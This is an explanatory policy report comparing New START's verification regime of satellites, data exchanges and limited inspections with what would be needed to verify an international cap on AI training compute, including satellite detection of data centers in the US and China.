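# Checking a Limit on AI Training Runs with Satellites and a Capped Number of Inspections: What New START's Design Could and Could Not Verify

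## What would a limit on a training run ask inspectors to check?

A limit on AI training runs is a proposed kind of international agreement in which states cap the amount of computation that anyone may spend on a single AI model. Each party would need a way to verify that the others were complying. Arms control treaties have done this in several ways. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, combined satellites and other remote means with data exchanges and at most 18 on-site inspections a year. Whether a similar mix could work for computing depends on what the parties would have to check, which in turn depends on how developers train models.

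The question became more pressing in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities in three steps, the last of which is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors published on 24 November, examined how governance goals could become "concrete, checkable claims" and cautioned that the available mechanisms vary in maturity. Neither text is a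 draft treaty with a computing limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came closer by proposing an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training.

### Training runs and how to count them

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and this whole computation is a training run. Developers usually begin with pre-training, on a vast and general body of text, and follow it with post-training, which makes the model better at particular kinds of work. Running the finished model to produce answers or actions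 is called inference.

Nearly all of this work consists of additions and multiplications. One such operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the size of a run is its total number of FLOP. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine.) The total depends roughly on the size of the model and the amount of data (Bhatia 2026, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian translation of a New York Times article). A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 160 trillion tokens of text would therefore take 6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^14, or about 10^27 FLOP.

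Bhatia's figures for OpenAI's models give an idea of the scale:

| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 |

These are estimates, because the large AI companies do not publish the details of their training. When a developer reports no total, outsiders infer it from other information. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* lists estimates based on the hardware and training time, the cost of the run, or the finished model's benchmark scores.

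There are two main reasons to write a limit in FLOP. First, more computation has tended to produce more capable models. Bhatia gave three generations of GPT the same opening words about what Albert Einstein is known for. GPT-1 continued with a pointless telephone conversation, GPT-2 with a biography full of errors, and GPT-3.5 with a mostly sensible paragraph. Second, large amounts of computation require chips, electricity and buildings, which other states have some chance of counting.

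FLOP are only a proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). They use a compute threshold, the total above which a rule applies, because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to work out how the better rule would operate. Compute can also be a misleading measure. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had shifted its effort towards post-training. A ceiling on pre-training alone would miss progress made through post-training.

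### Chips and data centers

An AI chip is a processor that performs a great many of these operations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which chipmakers first developed for computer graphics. A data center is a building or campus that houses such chips, along with the power supply, cooling and cabling that let thousands of them work on one job. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets that unit at 1,979 trillion operations per second for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers.

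A run's size then follows from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

The third term accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent of peak, a common assumption, 100,000 H100s would perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days and reach 10^27 in a little under five months. Many runs use 16-bit numbers instead, which halves the chips' speed and doubles the time.

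This fits what OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the company pre-trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data center in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This was OpenAI's largest training project so far.

### Verification and national technical means

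Scher and Thiergart describe verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that the other is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verification rarely proves that a state is honest, but it makes cheating more likely to be discovered, which may be enough to deter it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add that detection should be reliable and should happen before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. A training run that lasts three months leaves very little time for this.

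Some methods work without the other side's permission. National technical means are a state's own remote ways of watching another, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, for anything a state can do unilaterally. Their list includes satellite and infrared imagery, monitoring of electricity use, customs records, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers. The most familiar method that requires consent is the on-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors under agreed rules. Inspections usually accompany declarations, in which each party formally reports its own sites, equipment or activities for others to check. Wasil and colleagues also consider rules for the chips themselves, which could automatically report their location or use, but much of that technology still needs development.

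### A reference case

Suppose two states agree that no training run may exceed 10^27 FLOP and that each state must declare every data center able to reach that total. The count includes both pre-training and post-training. If a developer resumes training an existing model, the new computation is added to the model's previous total. Otherwise, a developer could get around the limit by splitting one large run into several smaller ones.

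The limit of 10^27 FLOP is illustrative, but it is close to the size of the largest runs of 2026. Bhatia estimates that GPT-6 Astra's training run was just under it, and by some informal estimates other models of the year were slightly over. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs at roughly 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued without a limit, the largest runs would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2027 and 2.5 × 10^28 in 2028. The reference case therefore amounts to a freeze at roughly the present scale, and data centers that can exceed the limit already exist.

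Almost any data center would be "able to reach that total" given enough time, so the two states would have to write a period into the agreement. At 40 percent of peak speed, a 90-day run at the ceiling needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents, while a year-long run needs only about 40,000. The choice of period would therefore determine which sites the agreement covers, and the effect in China could be considerable. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI had earlier put the previous record holder at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, so 7 percent of Colossus 2 should come to at least 49,000. That is enough for a year-long run at the ceiling, though perhaps not for a 90-day one.

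### Five claims to check

Earlier work splits the task in two. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs, and Scher and Thiergart separate finding the chips from showing that known chips are not carrying out a large run. A finer division is more useful here, since a method that settles one part of the problem may do nothing for another. A state that says it is complying with the reference case is making five claims:

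1. Every capable site has been declared.
2. The declared capacity of each site is right.
3. A declared run stayed under the ceiling.
4. The chips did what was declared, for instance inference and not training.
5. No run took place elsewhere.

Claim 1 is that there are no undeclared sites. Inspectors cannot establish this by visiting declared sites. The other state has to search for undeclared ones, and its confidence that there are none depends on how likely the search would have been to find a hidden data center if one existed.

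Claim 2 concerns a known place and a number that inspectors could in principle count. An error in that number matters because capacity limits how much computation a site can do. A site with 30,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of peak could perform about 7.5 × 10^26 operations in a year, too few to break the ceiling by itself in that time. If the site actually held 60,000, it could break the ceiling within the year.

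An accurate chip count reveals much less about compliance at bigger sites. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs about 2.5 × 10^27 operations in a year, two and a half times the ceiling, but all of that may be legal. The operator might have trained three separate models at 8 × 10^26 FLOP each, or trained one model at 9 × 10^26 and used the chips for the rest of the year to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need to check claims 3 and 4 to distinguish these cases from a single forbidden run. Claim 3 concerns the size of a run that the state has declared, and claim 4 concerns how the rest of the chips' time was used. If a state declares that half of a site's work is inference and the other side cannot confirm it, that half could be used for hidden training, or for extra training left out of a declared run's total.

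Claim 5 is separate from claim 1 because a state could declare every capable site and still break the ceiling somewhere else. A run can grow by lasting longer or by using more chips, and Epoch AI notes that developers can also distribute training across more clusters, which are groups of chips wired together. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to happen in a few large data centers if there are no restrictions, but under a ban, a cheating state might link many smaller ones, each with perhaps 5,000 chips. Eight sites of that size, filled with H100s, could together reach 10^27 FLOP in a year if linking them slowed training only slightly. The rule in the reference case would not require the state to declare any of the eight. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than hope to detect secret data centers, and they warn that even relatively small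 sites may need monitoring. A regime of satellites and a few visits starts with buildings rather than chips, so claim 5 would be hard for it to verify.

Much AI hardware is also outside the best-known companies. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 the five best-resourced AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If those two countries were the only parties to an agreement, roughly 18 percent would be in countries not bound by it, and a developer from either state might be able to rent that compute.

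## How did New START check its limits?

New START limited things that are much easier to count than FLOP. The United States and Russia signed the treaty in April 2010 to cap their long-range nuclear forces: land-based missiles that can reach another continent (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, and both sides had until February 2018 to get under the limits, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that supported the treaty. Each side had to check that the other's numbers were true without permanent monitors on the other's territory.

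### Three limits

The fullest official account of the rules is the State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which went to the Senate together with the White House's *Letter of Transmittal* (2010). Each side could have no more than:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, added together
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

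A launcher is the underground silo, large truck or submarine tube from which a missile is fired. A missile counted as deployed while it was in an operational launcher. If a crew took it out for maintenance, the missile and the launcher both became non-deployed, and the owner had five days to report the change. The limit of 800 also covered empty launchers because a state with many spare ones could load them quickly and "break out" of the other two limits.

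New START counted each reentry vehicle actually on a missile as one warhead. A reentry vehicle is the cone that carries a weapon back down through the atmosphere. START I, the 1991 treaty that came before, had assigned the same number of warheads to every missile of a given type, whatever it carried. New START still assigned a number to bombers, one warhead each, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an actual count would have come to zero. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, which the United States hoped to deal with in later negotiations.

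No single instrument could check all three limits:

| Limit | What each side declared | What satellites could show | What inspectors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers | The number, type and location of all of them, with serial numbers | Bases, silos, submarines and bombers in the open | That the missiles and bombers at a base matched the data |
| 1,550 warheads | The number on each missile | Almost nothing directly | The number on one missile of their choice per visit |
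| 800 launchers and bombers | The number and location, including empty launchers | Construction, and the destruction of old launchers | That an "empty" launcher was empty and a converted one could no longer fire its missile |

### Satellites, data and serial numbers

According to the Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, each side got most of its information from its own satellites and other national technical means, which it would have run even without a treaty. New START protected this source of information by prohibiting each party from destroying, blinding or jamming the other's satellites, and from using concealment that impeded verification. For example, a party could not hide its missiles or launchers at test ranges.

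The ban on concealment did not apply to the parties' usual covering practices at ICBM bases or to shelters that protected weapons from the weather. A stricter ban would have disrupted normal operations, but these exceptions meant that satellite photographs of a base did not necessarily show everything on it.

Other rules gave satellites more to photograph. When a party scrapped a heavy bomber, it had to leave the remains in view for 60 days. When it took down a shelter for mobile missiles, it had to leave the foundations visible so that the other side could see that the site was not back in use.

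The parties also exchanged databases of their forces within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and updated all of the data every six months. Between updates, they sent each other notifications through offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. They had to report most changes within five days. Changes in the number of warheads on a missile were exempt from this rule, but inspectors received current figures when they visited a base. By May 2012 the two countries had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

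Serial numbers connected the database to the weapons. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each side marked every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber with a unique identifier that it could never change. An inspector who read a number in a storage hall could look up whether that missile was supposed to be there. An extra missile would have a number that was missing from the database or listed at another location. The Congressional Research Service reports the objection that, because Russia assigned the numbers itself, the United States could not be certain that each was unique. Inspectors would discover two missiles with the same number only if they found both, or if they found one at a different site from the one listed in the database.

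Missile test data played a smaller part. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements of its own performance, known as telemetry. START I required the parties to share this for nearly every test. Under New START, each side shared it for the same number of launches, up to five a year, and chose which of its own launches to include. START I limited how much weight missiles could carry and used tests to work out how many warheads to assign to each type. New START did neither, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the United States did not need telemetry to check compliance.

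Disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a confidential forum that normally met at least twice a year. It had no outside judge, so a disagreement ended only when both governments accepted an answer. If one side built a new kind of weapon and claimed the treaty did not cover it, the other could raise the matter in the commission but could not force a delay in deployment.

### One inspection, from notice to report

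Each side could make up to ten Type One inspections a year, at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* describes the procedure in enough detail to show how an American team would inspect a Russian base with missiles in silos.

The United States gave notice at least 32 hours before its team arrived in Russia. The notice included the arrival time but not the base to be inspected. Up to ten inspectors landed at one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examined their equipment. The team leader named the base within four hours of landing.

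Russia then had one hour to freeze activity there. After that, no one could remove a missile from the site, or any closed vehicle or container large enough to hold one. No one could open a silo door or start work on the warheads. The escorts also had to say how many of the base's missiles were present. If fewer than half were there, the team could choose another base or go home without using up an inspection, so Russia could not waste American inspections by sending its missiles away.

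Once the base was named, the escorts had 24 hours to get the team there. In a briefing of up to an hour, the team then received written figures that included the number of warheads on each deployed missile. After the briefing, the team leader chose one missile for a warhead count and, if the base had any, one launcher that Russia had declared empty. Because the choice came after the briefing, Russia had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would pick.

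The inspectors used a satellite positioning receiver to confirm that they were at the right silo. They watched the door open from within about 50 meters and kept the top of the silo in view, so that no one could take a warhead away unnoticed. The Russian crew could prepare the front of the missile for viewing inside the silo or move it to a nearby building. If the crew used a building, the inspectors first checked that it contained no other warheads, then watched or sealed the exits.

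The crew could prepare the missile out of the inspectors' sight, putting covers over the reentry vehicles to hide their design. Some covers were rigid, some were soft, and others had a rigid frame under a soft outer layer. The inspectors could look at the covers beforehand and measure those with a fixed shape. Each reentry vehicle had to have its own cover, or its own cone within a larger rigid cover, so that inspectors could count them. Every inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look, from no more than five meters away. If Russia had declared three warheads on the missile, the inspectors should have seen three covered cones. Arms control specialists use the term "managed access" for this kind of arrangement, which lets inspectors confirm an agreed fact while other secrets stay hidden.

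Missiles can also carry decoys and ballast, which did not count as warheads. The host had to satisfy the inspectors that any such object was not nuclear, and could do so with a neutron detector. The team chose a point on the object and took two readings there. The object passed if the average was no higher than a threshold based on background radiation.

After the count, the inspectors checked the viewing area for warheads the crew might have taken off the missile. They also had up to 24 hours to examine the base's maintenance facility, where they counted spare missiles, read serial numbers and looked for anything undeclared. Part of the team could do this during the warhead count.

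Finally, the team leader wrote a factual report in English and Russian, which an escort also signed. If inspectors still had a question about an object or a building, they could have the escorts photograph it for the report, but they could not take photographs themselves. They could also record ambiguities, and the host could add explanations. The report did not include a verdict on whether Russia was complying. The American government decided that and could take any concerns to the commission.

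Each side could make eight Type Two inspections a year, which dealt with weapons that were not deployed. Inspectors could search the whole of a storage depot, repair facility, test range or similar site, check that canisters declared empty were empty, and read the serial numbers on nearly all the missiles there, but they did not count warheads on missiles. Other Type Two inspections confirmed that a party had destroyed or converted a weapon, or that it was no longer using a closed site for treaty-limited forces. Type Two inspections were also shorter, normally limited to 24 hours, or 12 for confirming a destruction or conversion.

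Neither type allowed inspectors to visit a place that had never been in the database. If Russia had built a secret missile base, the United States would have had to find it by other means.

### Tracking a missile from the factory

The Votkinsk plant, where Russia builds mobile ICBMs, shows how the instruments worked together. Under START I, American monitors watched the factory's gates constantly until that treaty expired in December 2009. Satellites alone were a poor substitute because they could not observe the plant all the time. The Congressional Research Service also says that when the plant was busy, it was hard to tell which vehicles were carrying missiles.

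New START required Russia to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the Votkinsk plant, including the missile's type and serial number and the plant's coordinates. The United States then knew when to point its satellites at the plant and what they should see. The missile had to reach another declared site within 30 days. Russia then had to report the missile's new location, where American inspectors might later find it and read its serial number.

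Although a dishonest government would not have announced a missile it wanted to hide, the rule made hiding one riskier because any missile that left the factory without notice was itself a violation. A single satellite image could be enough to raise the issue, whereas without the rule the same image would have shown only a factory making a legal product. Russia would also have had to keep the missile away from every declared base for as long as it wanted to hide it, because an inspector might find a number that was not in the database if the missile came in for maintenance.

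Low missile production also made the limits easier to check. Russia was adding six or seven missiles a year when the treaty was new, according to the Congressional Research Service, compared with dozens in the 1980s. The United States therefore had few movements to follow, and Russia would have needed years to build a large hidden force at that rate.

### Was the regime too thin?

START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year: 15 to check data or visit a few listed "suspect sites", ten to count warheads, and three at closed facilities. New START allowed 18, and the reduction became one of the main arguments in the 2010 Senate debate.

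In *New START* (2010), a working group convened by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that verification should have become stricter as forces shrank, because a given number of hidden weapons matters more when each side has fewer. The group objected to the loss of factory monitoring and of most test data. A host also now had 24 hours to get inspectors to a site, up from nine, and the group argued that this left more time to hide things.

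The treaty's supporters answered that each inspection covered more. Under START I, checking a base's data and counting its warheads took two visits, while a Type One inspection combined them. If a Type One inspection counts as two, the new total is also 28. The number of Russian sites to inspect had also fallen, from about 70 under START I to 35, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility.

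That comparison depends on how one counts:

| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Sites | about 70 | 35 |
| Inspections per site | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Inspections per site, counting each Type One as two | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Mullen's "almost twice" is correct only if a Type One inspection counts double. The Congressional Research Service also gives different numbers of sites, 60 under START I and 34 under New START. The counts may differ because the higher one includes sites in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet bases. With 60 and 34, actual visits per site rise only from 0.47 to 0.53. START I also let the parties inspect destroyed and converted weapons without using any of the 28 inspections, whereas under New START these visits counted toward the eight Type Two inspections. The supporters were right that coverage of each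 site did not fall, but "equivalent to 28" is generous.

Heritage's complaint about the 24 hours overlooks the freeze, which required a host to stop moving missiles off the site within one hour, however long the inspectors took to arrive. A host that broke this rule would have been moving large missiles in a hurry, possibly in view of satellites. The longer deadline was meant to allow safe transport and reduce late arrivals due to bad weather.

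The criticisms of the warhead count were stronger. Heritage noted that the State Department had found some Russian covers too large under START I, which made it harder to be sure how many warheads were underneath. New START required covers to leave the number of warheads clear, but it set no maximum size. Heritage also warned that neutron detectors can miss highly enriched uranium, so a uranium-based warhead might pass as a harmless object. Supporters could reply that New START improved on the earlier treaties by being the first to check the number of warheads on individual missiles, though this does not solve the problem with the detectors.

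The two sides disagreed most about mobile missiles, which Russia could in principle keep at secret sites. Heritage thought the regime could not detect large-scale cheating of this kind. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation conceded in *New START and Verification* (2011) that the United States could never be completely sure of Russian compliance, but considered complete certainty the wrong standard. It cited an assessment by Gates and the military leadership that Russia would not be able to cheat on a militarily significant scale. They based this assessment partly on verification and partly on the ability of American forces to survive an attack and respond.

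The supporters' case also relied on experience from START I, under which the United States had spent 15 years counting Russian missiles by 2010. That experience made New START's lighter verification easier to accept. The Congressional Research Service says it had made American officials much less worried that Russia had hidden extra missiles, and any hidden before the 1990s would by then have been old and probably badly maintained.

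Supporters also argued that the inspections would deter cheating. The inspections tested whether the declarations were true and were never meant to add up to a full count of Russia's warheads. Edward Warner, the Pentagon's representative at the negotiations, told senators that each side would know the other had a good chance of uncovering discrepancies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. That chance depends on the size of the violation and the number of visits.

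### Nine years of inspections, then none

For nine years, both countries used almost all of their inspections. Each made all 18 in 2011. By 18 October 2012, with more than three months left in the treaty's second year, the United States had made 14 and Russia 12, according to the official tally, *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* (2012). By the spring of 2020, the two countries had made 328 inspections in total. Nine full years at 36 inspections a year come to 324, and the tenth year had only just begun, so they can have left very few unused.

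The Covid-19 pandemic halted inspections in March 2020. Data exchanges and notifications continued, and in February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed.

The inspections never resumed. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, arguing that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working on equal terms. Russia used a clause that let a party temporarily exempt a facility in exceptional circumstances to exempt all of its facilities at once. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* had described such exemptions as infrequent, with examples such as a natural disaster or an air base supporting a military operation.

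In January 2023, the US government told Congress that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2022, although it thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of the year. Satellites could still observe silos, submarines and bombers, but the US had relied on inspectors most for the number of warheads on each missile.

President Vladimir Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped providing the treaty's data and notifications. The United States withheld its own in response over the following months. Each side then had to rely mainly on its national technical means. The two countries continued to notify each other of missile launches, as required by a separate 1988 agreement.

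New START expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal under which the United States and Russia would stay within the old limits for six months while they talked about a new treaty. Lewis pointed out that the deal had no verification and no agreed definitions, which left Russia free to do more or less what it wanted. Six months from February ended in August, and as far as is publicly known, no treaty with inspections had replaced New START by early December 2026.

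### Why the design worked while it lasted

New START's checks relied on the fact that an ICBM stays in service for many years. An inspector could read the number on a missile months after a satellite had photographed it, and inspectors who arrived two or three days after giving notice could still find what they had come to count. Once a training run is over, however, the chips that carried it out look the same as chips used all year to serve customers, so an inspector who arrives afterwards has to rely on records of what the chips did. Data centers and their chips do last, so a declaration of their locations and capacity is closer to what New START verified than a declaration of the size of a run.

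Missiles were also confined to a small number of known places. Silos are fixed, and mobile missiles need long-term support from a maintenance facility. New START required deployed ICBMs to be based only at declared bases, though mobile missiles could leave for exercises. Missiles that were not deployed had to be at declared sites or in transit between them. With about 35 sites, 18 visits a year made a noticeable difference. An agreement on AI training would begin without a comparable list of sites, or 15 years of earlier inspections to show that the list was complete.

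Lastly, the parties agreed on what they were counting. The treaty's protocol defines 90 terms. To count as "distinguishable", for example, a bomber converted to carry only conventional weapons had to differ from a nuclear one in ways that satellites or inspectors could see. By contrast, the 2002 Moscow Treaty limited each side to 2,200 deployed warheads but did not define the term, so each government counted in its own way and neither could check the other's figure. A compute limit could have the same problem if one state counted post-training towards the ceiling and the other did not. Both could report honestly and still disagree about whether a run was legal.

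## Can satellites find the places where large training runs could happen?

To check claim 1, that the other side had declared every capable site, a state would have to compile its own list of data centers and compare it with the declared one. The sites that matter most in the reference case are large. The 40,000 or more H100-equivalents needed to reach 10^27 FLOP within a year draw tens or hundreds of megawatts. Most of the equipment that removes their heat stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

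### From a lead to a building

Analysts usually learn of a data center from other sources before they look for it in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute compiles its public database of AI data centers, the first lead is typically a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another organization's database. For example, a New York Times story alerted the researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Knowing only that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the area and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found buildings that closely resembled an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

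For a broad search of this kind, they use Google Earth and Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose images are free and frequent. Each Sentinel-2 pixel covers ten meters, which is enough to show bare earth and new roofs but not machinery. A search for newly cleared land could also miss many data centers. Davis (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Replacing Farms, Forests, and Desert*, cites a Washington Post analysis of 93 large American data centers, only about 60 percent of which stood on former farmland, forest or other undeveloped land.

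The researchers then buy commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less and look for three things:

- **Cooling equipment.** Rectangular units with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel-powered and form a row of plain boxes along the side of the building.
- **A substation.** Even a site with its own power plant almost always connects to the grid eventually, so it needs equipment to receive high-voltage power.

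Factories and warehouses may have one or two of these features, but the combination is distinctive. A large flat-roofed building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

The pattern has exceptions. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one of these data centers can house tens of thousands of AI chips. In China, operators often put a roof over the substation. Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou province, is a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026).

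In the United States, permits fill many of the gaps. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may contain the address, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. It might not reveal who is behind the project. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Meta, which operated through a holding company called Wildcat LLC.

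Satellite monitoring works much better when analysts know roughly where to look. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. This is a serious limitation for claim 1. A state would not publicize an undeclared site, so the other side would need a lead from another source, such as an informant, a shipment of chips or a request for a grid connection.

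### What thermal images add

An ordinary photograph can show that a data center is finished, but not whether it is running. A thermal camera records the heat coming off roofs and cooling units. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* describes a drone flight in March 2026 over a 50-megawatt hall that had supposedly opened the previous October. The rooftop cooling units were installed but uniformly cold, so SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, concluded that the hall was not yet operating.

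A state can refuse to let another state's drones into its airspace. Satellites don't need that permission, but their thermal images are less detailed. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) released an image of a large computing site in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters across. Payload, a space industry newsletter, reported that the satellite's camera had failed by then. SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026 and was releasing new images of energy facilities by May, according to Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*.

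According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the Rockdale bitcoin mine uses 700 megawatts. That is more than most AI data centers use. An analyst can tell from heat that a building contains a lot of working equipment, but needs other evidence to conclude that the equipment is for AI.

### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists tested ordinary satellite photographs on two known sites. Its analyst compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, from May 2024 to November 2025 with announcements by Khazna, the company building a 100-megawatt data center there. The analyst also tried to identify each piece of equipment at Colossus, a completed data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI.

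Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground at Ajman. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported this, showing the site's outline and disturbed earth inside it. On 21 April 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025, but its April statement said the first phase would be completed in December 2026, a date that fitted the images much better.

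The earliest Ajman image may be the most relevant to undeclared sites. It was taken in May 2024, five months before the announcement, and shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. The analyst could recognize them as the beginnings of a data center only because Khazna later said what it was building.

At Colossus, the analyst identified the main hall, three substations, gas turbines, backup generators and two types of cooling equipment. A map from the local utility confirmed two of the substations. xAI had permits for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35. Someone had hired a plane to take the photographs, though the Federation of American Scientists argues that a satellite could also have provided the count. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

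The Memphis case is a good model for checking a declared site because the analysts could compare an official number with what they saw. Neither case tested whether analysts could have found the site without being told about it. Images also show little about who uses a data center. Anthropic has rented all of Colossus's computing capacity since May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and outsiders know this from an agreement between the companies.

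### A test inside China

Analysts can often fall back on permits and company filings in the United States, but they have less to work with in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) note in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers does not file an American-style annual report, that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

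Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to examine Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but high-resolution images showed far fewer cooling towers in the northern zone than in the other two. The researchers concluded that the northern buildings probably did not contain powerful AI chips. That left four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment.

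They also found signs that some of these were running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, the tower fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. By November 2026, the researchers believed three of the four buildings were operating, with a total capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Their 90 percent interval ran from 36,000 to 141,000, so the site is probably large enough for a year-long run at the ceiling.

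Construction of a new campus can give a state looking for it well over a year to notice it before its chips are ready. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that land clearing began in October 2023 and that the first AI building was operating by June 2025, 20 months later. Two more buildings followed, one by May 2026 and the other by August 2026. A data center in an existing building would give less warning.

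Horinger was an easier test than a secret site would be. Huawei did not hide the campus, and an official ceremony marked the start of work. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training large models, and a local government notice in September 2026 reported that the fourth building was complete. The study therefore shows that outsiders can analyze a large Chinese data center without American-style permits, but not that they would find one that officials never mentioned.

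Cottier and Bye also searched China's major hubs for AI data centers and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One of these is also in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it has 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI can say only that the chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

### How much of the world's capacity is on the map?

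Epoch AI estimates that, as of 3 December 2026, its database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The researchers compare the total capacity of the sites they have studied with an estimate of all the AI chips sold. The percentage is uncertain because both numbers are uncertain.

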